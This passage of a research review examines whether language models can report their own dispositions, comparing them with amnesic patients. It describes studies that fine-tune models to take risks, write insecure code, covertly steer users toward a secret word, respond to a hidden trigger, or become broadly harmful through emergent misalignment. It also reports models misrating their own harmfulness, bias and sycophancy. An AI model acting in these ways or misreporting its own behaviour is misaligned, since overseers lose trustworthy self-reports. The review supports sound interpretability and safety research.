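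This is weaker evidence against the models than it seems. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that even in people, broad traits rarely correlate above about .20 with a specific behaviour. An agreeable woman, for example, may still refuse to change her mind about a moral dilemma.

Contreras came closer to using an informant. He gave his 25 models everyday requests, collected 2,500 responses, and had 151 people rate a sample of 300 on the same five traits as the questionnaire. Three of the models also rated the responses, except those from their own developers' models. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models.

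| Trait | Self-ratings and human raters | Self-ratings and model raters | Human and model raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts and engages) | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference (withholds its own judgement) | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness (refuses unclear requests) | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness (original and opinionated) | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity (adds preambles and offers) | .40 | .20 | .53 |

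The average correlation between the models' self-ratings and human ratings was .09, whereas students' self-ratings on broad traits had a median correlation of .54 with their informants' ratings. Noise in the human ratings would have allowed correlations of .55 to .78, so it doesn't explain the difference. Guardedness is the clearest failure, because human raters saw stable differences in how cautious the models were. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself far less guarded than the average model, while people found it slightly more guarded than average. The correlation for verbosity was higher, at .40, but with only 25 models even that could be due to chance.

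For responsiveness, self-ratings agreed much better with the model raters than with the human ones, though the difference only just reached significance. This is a reason for caution about using models as informants, because the agreement may reflect a shared idea of what a good assistant is like, much as a patient and his daughter may both favor flattering words.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in the advice models give. The study turned questionnaire statements into dilemmas, such as whether to book a bargain holiday before checking one's savings. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. The study used only dilemmas that divided people, who preferred the impulsive action in 30 to 70 per cent of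 cases, so recommending it slightly more than half the time is not very impulsive. Stronger evidence of a mismatch is that models' self-ratings often failed to predict which models would give more impulsive advice.

### When the model can see its own answers

Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether narrower questions would predict behaviour better. They asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions towards the exact behaviour they would then measure, such as turning over cards carefully in that particular game. For each model and task, they ran about 54 versions with different settings and instructions, and checked whether the behaviour varied with the stated attitude or intention. The models did the task either in the same conversation as the questionnaire or in a separate one.

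| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in one setting and the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Social bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

When the questionnaire and the tasks were in the same conversation, the average correlation for the first three tasks was .40, similar to that between intentions and behaviour in people. Answers to Big Five questions still did not predict behaviour. But the model can read its questionnaire answers while it does the task and may simply act consistently with them, in which case the self-report would influence the behaviour it was supposed to describe.

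Separate conversations remove that possibility, and the link between self-reports and behaviour disappeared for sycophancy. The last column helps to explain why. Sycophantic behaviour in one setting was unrelated to that in the other, so there was no stable disposition for a self-report to describe. The best evidence of accurate self-description is for honesty, although only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive link across all tasks combined. Behaviour on social bias was very stable, but the more firmly a model stated that it would avoid bias, the more stereotyped its answers were. The researchers expected this from studies of people, but the self-report is still misleading.

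### Whose personality the answers describe

Developers and users can tell a model to play a character, called a persona, and its self-ratings usually change to match. When Han and colleagues assigned models an agreeable persona, the models' agreeableness ratings rose sharply, but how often they gave in to a user changed little and inconsistently. Kocielnik and colleagues found that personas often made self-reports more stable between conversations, but did not create a link between self-reports and behaviour in any model that had lacked one.

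Personas affect some of a model's behaviour. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) found that an assigned personality showed in the social media posts a model wrote. Tone may be easier to change than decisions, but even the change in tone may not last. In *Stable Personas*, a 2026 study of long conversations, models given strongly marked personas kept rating themselves the same way while observers' ratings of those traits fell. Garland's amnesic patients also gave steady self-ratings that their caregivers disputed, but each was describing one person, whereas a model's answers may describe the character in its instructions or the helpful assistant its developers trained it to be.

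### Do the questions mean the same thing for a model?

A personality test assumes that each answer depends on the underlying trait in a known way:

answer = baseline + loading × trait + error

An item's loading is how strongly the answer rises or falls with the trait. "I am talkative" should have a positive loading on extraversion and "I am quiet" a negative one. To compare two groups, researchers need the baselines and loadings to be the same in both, which is called measurement invariance. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) found that the loadings for models differed substantially from those for people. It concludes that either models don't have personality in the human sense or the tests measure something else in them. Either way, a model's extraversion score doesn't mean the same thing as a person's.

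Serapio-García and colleagues, who argue for the tests, gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires and 11 related ones, using 1,250 versions of the surrounding text. Models without instruction training failed badly, but in the best models, including GPT-4o, scores on the two Big Five questionnaires correlated .90 on average. In the larger instruction-trained models, higher agreeableness scores also went with lower aggression scores, as they do in people.

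However, much of the variation came from short biographies in the prompts, such as one about a person who works in an animal shelter. The correlations therefore show that a model can play a character consistently across questionnaires. The aggression scores also came from a questionnaire, so they don't test whether the model's self-ratings are accurate. Similarly, Klein and colleagues could not have tested the accuracy of D.B.'s self-ratings by comparing them only with more of his self-ratings.

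Defenders can also point out that human questionnaires often fail strict invariance. *GYROval* notes that one well-known index of values fails it across cultures, and describes an approach that judges tests by outside criteria instead. That approach is reasonable, but behaviour is one such criterion, and the models' self-ratings mostly don't match it. Unsuitable human vocabulary can't be the whole problem either, since Contreras wrote his items for models and still found the gap. Tosato and colleagues also found that models answered adapted items no more steadily than the originals.

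### Knowledge of itself or of assistants in general

In *AgentHabit* (2026), 14 models chose the option that best described their usual behaviour on everyday tasks. They picked their actual most common behaviour 50.9 per cent of the time, against 33.3 per cent for random choice. This is a score of about 0.26 when corrected for chance in the same way as kappa. Even correct answers may not show that a model knows anything particular about itself, because it could score above chance by describing what AI assistants usually do.

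Klein and colleagues faced the same problem with D.B., and compared his self-ratings with other families' ratings of their own parents. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) made a similar comparison for models. They measured behaviours such as lying under pressure in nine evaluations, and asked models to predict how often they would show each one. The predictions correlated only .04 with behaviour, or .24 when the models saw the exact test items. When the models were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, the correlation was .28. Other models' answers about themselves also predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answers did.

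D.B.'s self-ratings passed this test, but the models' predictions did not. If the models behaved very alike, each had little distinctive behaviour to predict, which could hide some self-knowledge. But asking in the first person shifted the predictions in the wrong direction, with models predicting less harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general.

These failures don't show that a system needs episodic memories to describe its own dispositions. Contreras suggests that training may teach a model to describe itself as a helpful assistant without making the description match its behaviour. The model would be repeating a description it had learned, as D.B. might have repeated his daughter's opinion of him. To test whether a model can do more than repeat learned descriptions, researchers need to know which descriptions of its behaviour were in its training data.

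## Language models trained into a new disposition and asked about it

Researchers can train a new behaviour into a model by fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model's weights. This lets them control which descriptions of that behaviour the model has seen. If the training examples show risky choices but never call them risky, the model has no new description of itself to repeat. The researchers can then ask whether its self-description has changed along with its behaviour, as Tulving asked about K.C. and Garland about her seven patients.

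### Risky choices and insecure code

Betley and colleagues introduced this method in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) reports that Betley's team fine-tuned models on examples of broad tendencies, such as seeking or avoiding risk. The models could then report the tendency fairly accurately, with no examples of it in the conversation.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments with openly available models. They trained the models on one of three behaviours:

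- Risk: choosing, for example, a 50 per cent chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one.
- Code: writing programs with security flaws.
- Word game: steering a person into saying a secret word, *ring* or *spring*, without using the word or revealing the aim.

The researchers then asked each model questions about itself, such as whether it preferred risk or safety, or how secure its code was on a scale from 0 to 100. After the word game, they asked the model for a dictionary definition of the word it wanted the user to say. Answers fitted the training 100 per cent of the time for risk, 85 per cent for code, and 66 and 56 per cent for the two secret words.

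A further test counts against the possibility that a model gets such scores just by giving the worse-sounding answer to everything. When the researchers applied the change learned from risky choices to questions about code, only about 20 per cent of answers described insecure code. With the change learned from insecure code, about 10 per cent of answers to questions about risk were risk-seeking.

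In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on risky or safe choices had much the same effect as adding a steering vector, one fixed list of numbers, to its internal activity. In a model trained to choose safely, the words closest to this vector included *cautious* and *lowering*. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model already represents concepts such as caution, and that training strengthens one of them.

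This makes the self-descriptions weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because a model whose concept of risk has been amplified might call anyone a risk-taker. To rule this out, researchers would have to ask it about other people too, as Klein and colleagues did when they asked D.B. to rate his daughter.

A general concept also leaves out exceptions. Wang and colleagues trained a model to take risks only when a trigger appeared in its instructions. The model followed this rule almost perfectly in new examples but was worse than the untrained model at reporting that it had a trigger, though Betley and colleagues had earlier got better results. A patient who has only trait summaries might have similar trouble with exceptions.

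### Reporting how much each feature matters

Plunkett and colleagues tested more detailed self-descriptions. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for instance, chose between flats that differed in five ways, including floor area and ceiling height. The researchers gave each feature a random importance from −100 to 100, and the character picked the option with the higher score:

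score = Σ (importance of feature × value of feature)

Suppose floor area has an importance of 80 and ceiling height −60, and the two flats are equal on the other three features. Flat A scores 0.9 for area and 0.5 for height, so its total is 72 − 30 = 42. Flat B scores 0.5 for area and 0.1 for height, so its total is 40 − 6 = 34, and Macbeth takes flat A.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without ever stating how much each feature mattered to the character. They then used 5,000 new choices to work out how much each feature now mattered to the model's decisions. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it was weighing each feature. The table gives the correlations.

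| Ratings compared | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Intended importance and importance in the model's choices | .84 | .87 |
| Importance in its choices and its own report | .54 | .50 |
| Importance in its choices and the untrained model's report | .10 | −.01 |
| Importance in its choices and its report, after practice at reporting | .74 | .75 |

The untrained models' poor results rule out common sense as the explanation. For the last row, the researchers trained the models to give correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. This training also improved reports about 100 new characters whose preferences had not been trained into the models, from .46 to .71 in GPT-4o. The best correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting their own decisions is about .80.

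However, these were Macbeth's preferences, so the model may have learned them as facts about a character, much as D.B. once learned what his daughter was like. The experiment shows that a model can state a pattern it learned only from examples, but it is weaker evidence that the model can describe itself.

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen3, a family of open models. Models of every size learned to make the right choices, but only the largest showed signs of learning to report them. In a further run with that model, the choices changed long before the reports did. Early in training, its choices correlated .82 with the intended preferences, while its reports correlated only .25 with its choices. Later, these correlations rose to .92 and .83, although the researchers had never trained the model to report.

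A model can therefore have a new disposition that it can't yet describe. Similarly, the self-ratings of Garland's patients did not match how their caregivers now saw them. But a low correlation doesn't show that the early model was describing its *former* preferences, as those patients and K.R. seemed to do.

The delay also depends on the model and on how researchers ask. Atkinson and colleagues found no delay in a large model from another family, Gemma. When they let the Qwen model write out its reasoning before answering, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training. Perhaps it could work out its preferences step by step before it could state them directly, but this result comes from a single run.

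### Models made harmful, then corrected

Attitude to risk and taste in flats are narrow dispositions, but fine-tuning can also change a model's character broadly. In emergent misalignment, training on something as limited as wrong quiz answers makes a model harmful in general. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, used this effect to change three sizes of GPT-4.1 and then changed them back.

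The researchers fine-tuned the models on 800 wrong quiz answers or 6,000 pieces of insecure code, then on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they measured harmful behaviour with 320 provocative prompts, and they asked each model whether it was, for example, good or evil, honest or dishonest. The table gives average scores from 0 (harmless) to 1. Before training, both scores were close to zero.

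| Training | Harmful behaviour | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong quiz answers | .71 | .62 |
| Then correct quiz answers | .43 | .14 |
| Insecure code | .39 | .36 |
| Then secure code | .24 | .23 |

Across the 15 versions of the models, behaviour and self-rating had a rank correlation of .79. The self-ratings followed the change in both directions, but the models retrained on correct quiz answers rated themselves much less harmful than they were. This gap came mainly from the two smaller models. The behaviour score may exaggerate it, because the researchers kept only the most harmful of ten responses to each prompt.

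Another possible explanation for the self-ratings is that a model that gives harmful answers to most questions may also choose "evil" when asked about itself, because that is one more bad answer. Its self-rating would then be an example of its new behaviour, not a description of it. The researchers could test this by asking the same models whether a harmless person or program is good or evil. If the models called everyone evil, their self-ratings would be weak evidence of self-knowledge.

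*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also found that most models changed in this way described themselves in more varied and less accurate ways, often naming the wrong developer, rather than taking on one consistent bad character. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code seemed unaffected until the researchers told it to format its answers as computer code, whereas a patient's self-ratings would hardly depend on the answer format.

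The harmful changes that developers would most like to hear about are usually unintended. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) used 1,523 safety prompts to measure how each of 213 fine-tuned models had shifted from its original. They then trained an add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own shift in words. It worked to some extent even on models and kinds of harm that were not in its training. But the add-on had learned from the measured shifts of many other models, so the descriptions are more like readings from a brain scanner calibrated on other patients than a patient's own opinion of himself.

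### Predicting one's own answers

Earlier research tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict, for example, the second character of their response if they had to complete a certain sentence. They checked the prediction by giving the model that sentence in a separate conversation.

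Untrained models did little or no better than guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each model on up to 30,000 facts about its own behaviour. They trained a second model on the same number of facts about the first, then tested both on new kinds of task.

| Model whose answers they predicted | Its own accuracy | The other model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
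| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so general ability can't explain both results. More training data did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent.

The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent. The predictions had moved towards the new behaviour, although nobody had told the model about the change. Studies of patients also need this comparison between old and new behaviour.

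Binder and colleagues suggest that models predict properties of their own responses by self-simulation. Asked for the second letter of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount", a model would first compute the likely continuation, *Fuji*, and then pick out the *u*. This is close to introspective computation, in which a person imagines a situation and notes how he is inclined to act. The models failed to predict properties of long responses, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. Self-simulation would explain this failure too, since the models could not compute a whole story internally before answering.

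The advantage disappeared when the models had to predict something closer to a disposition than the second letter of a word: whether a model would give in when a user questioned its answer. Llama predicted itself correctly 74.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 76.5 per cent of the time.

### The dispute over privileged access

Philosophers say people have privileged access to their own mental states if they know them in a way that others can't. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person can feel but others have to infer from what she says or does. A model with privileged access should be able to report something about itself that an observer with the same public evidence could not.

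Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that Binder's models may have predicted each other badly simply because they were so different. A fairer test would compare each model with a nearly identical one, so they tested 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

Song and colleagues used pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical. They measured which sentence a model gave a higher probability, and also asked it which was better English. Both methods usually gave the right answer, but they agreed only weakly, with a kappa of about 0.25. The more alike two models were, the better one's answers predicted the other's probabilities, and a model's answers had no advantage in predicting its own probabilities beyond what this similarity explained.

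This is good evidence that models don't automatically have access to their own workings. It is weaker evidence against Binder and colleagues, because their models needed training before they could predict themselves, and Song and colleagues didn't train theirs to do this. Song and colleagues also didn't change their models' behaviour to see whether the models' answers changed too.

A model can sometimes estimate from its own text how much randomness its settings allow, but *In-Context Neurofeedback* reports that another model reading the same text does as well. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed.

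A model's report of a new disposition may be accurate without depending on that disposition. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, point out that fine-tuning could make a model choose risky options and, separately, make it call itself risk-seeking. The report would then match the behavior because both came from the same training, without any introspection. Betley and colleagues had raised this possibility about their own results.

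Morris and Plunkett know of only one experiment that rules it out. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, inserted a concept into a model's internal activity and asked whether the model noticed anything. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) says the model reported correctly about 20 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. But an inserted concept is a passing state, more like a sudden thought than a lasting trait.

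Atkinson and colleagues looked inside their models for a shared cause of choosing and reporting. They trained 32 pairs of models on one new character each. Both models in a pair made good choices, but only one reported its preferences accurately. The researchers estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. These two patterns of contributions were more alike in the models that reported accurately (average similarity .34) than in the others (.08).

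The difference seemed to lie in where the models stored the preferences. These models process text through 64 layers in sequence. In accurate models, layer 38 mattered most for both reporting and choosing. In inaccurate models, layer 38 still mattered most for reporting, but layer 49 mattered most for choosing. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that preferences stored this late come after the layers that could put them into words.

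An intervention supports this explanation. A medium-sized model with 40 layers could not report its preferences when the researchers trained all its layers, but did much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. This makes it less likely that the accurate models learned their choices and reports separately. However, the method compares groups, and the groups overlapped too much to show whether any single model's report is trustworthy.

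### Summary, simulation or learned description

Suppose researchers train a model on lotteries until it takes a 50 per cent chance of $100 over a certain $60, then ask whether it prefers risk or safety. It could arrive at an answer in at least three ways:

- Stored summary: the training has left something like "I take risks" in its weights, and the model produces this without considering a lottery.
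- Simulation: the model computes what it would choose in a lottery and names that kind of choice.
- Learned description: the model repeats what its training text says about AI assistants, which is that they are careful.

If the researchers could change only the part of the model that makes the choice, so that it takes the certain $60 again, the accounts would predict different answers.

| Account | Answer after training on lotteries | Answer once its choices are safe again |
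|---|---|---|
| Stored summary | Risk | Risk |
| Simulation | Risk | Safety |
| Learned description | Safety | Safety |

Bozoukov's models answered "risk", so a learned description can't explain their answers. But a learned description is still the best explanation of how models describe dispositions that nobody deliberately trained into them, given the poor results from questionnaires and from Blandfort and Pawar's prediction tests.

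The evidence on risk favours something like a stored summary. Bozoukov and colleagues reproduced nearly all of the effect by adding a single steering vector, which could hardly hold thousands of separate choices. This counts against an exemplar account, which would require the model to retrieve particular lotteries. Simulation fits Binder's results better, since the predictions changed when the behaviour did and failed when the response was too long to compute.

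Binder's experiment is the closest to the one in the table, but ordinary fine-tuning could have changed a stored summary along with the behaviour. Another difficulty, which may not arise with people, is that a single internal concept of risk could drive both the model's choice and its self-description. Weakening that concept would then change both, so a stored summary would give the same result as simulation. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to change the choice without changing the concept.

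Simulation also seems ill suited to traits. Blandfort and Pawar argue that a model computes the second letter of its answer while processing a single prompt, but that no single computation contains how often it gives in to users, because that rate depends on many different prompts. They tried to teach four models about their own traits by fine-tuning them on records of their behaviour. The models improved on the kinds of question they had practised, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their new self-descriptions partly matched their behaviour before the training.

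### How far the comparison with amnesia goes

*Memory Traces* (2024) compares language models with K.C. and asks whether the models fall between semantic dementia and episodic amnesia. It notes that models recollect poorly compared with people, but calls the likeness to K.C. superficial because his loss was much more severe. It also points out that Tulving defined episodic memory by the experience of remembering, which a recall test can't establish in a model.

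The fine-tuning experiments suggest a more specific similarity in how self-knowledge might form. Klein and colleagues hold that people can update what they know about their personalities without episodic memory. Fine-tuning works in a similar way, since each example shifts the weights slightly and leaves no record of the occasion. The experiments therefore show that a system can learn to describe a new disposition without storing each training example as a separate episode, but they don't show that K.C.'s brain did this.

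H.C., who has had amnesia since infancy, and perhaps R.J. are closer counterparts to a language model than K.C., because a model never had a period of normal episodic memory in which to form opinions of itself. H.C. still lives through events and can think about each one while she keeps it in mind, but Bozoukov's models learned from choices that the researchers had selected, so they were not observing their own conduct.

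Models learn from a great deal of text about AI assistants, and developers train them on how to describe themselves. A model's description of itself may therefore come from these sources rather than from knowledge of its own disposition, just as D.B. may have taken his opinion of himself from his daughter. Researchers can rule this out in a model by making the new preferences random, as Plunkett and colleagues did. They can also measure the same model before a change, after it and after reversing it, whereas studies of patients have to rely on what relatives remember.

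A model can also read a record of its past. Blandfort and Pawar showed models their own measured behaviour in some situations and asked them to predict it in others. The predictions correlated .19 with what the models did. A different model that read the same record reached .28, and models did no better with their own records than with another model's. They were using the record as an outside observer would. K.C. could have learned about himself from a diary in the same way. To rule this out, Plunkett and colleagues kept each model's choices out of the conversations in which they asked about its preferences.
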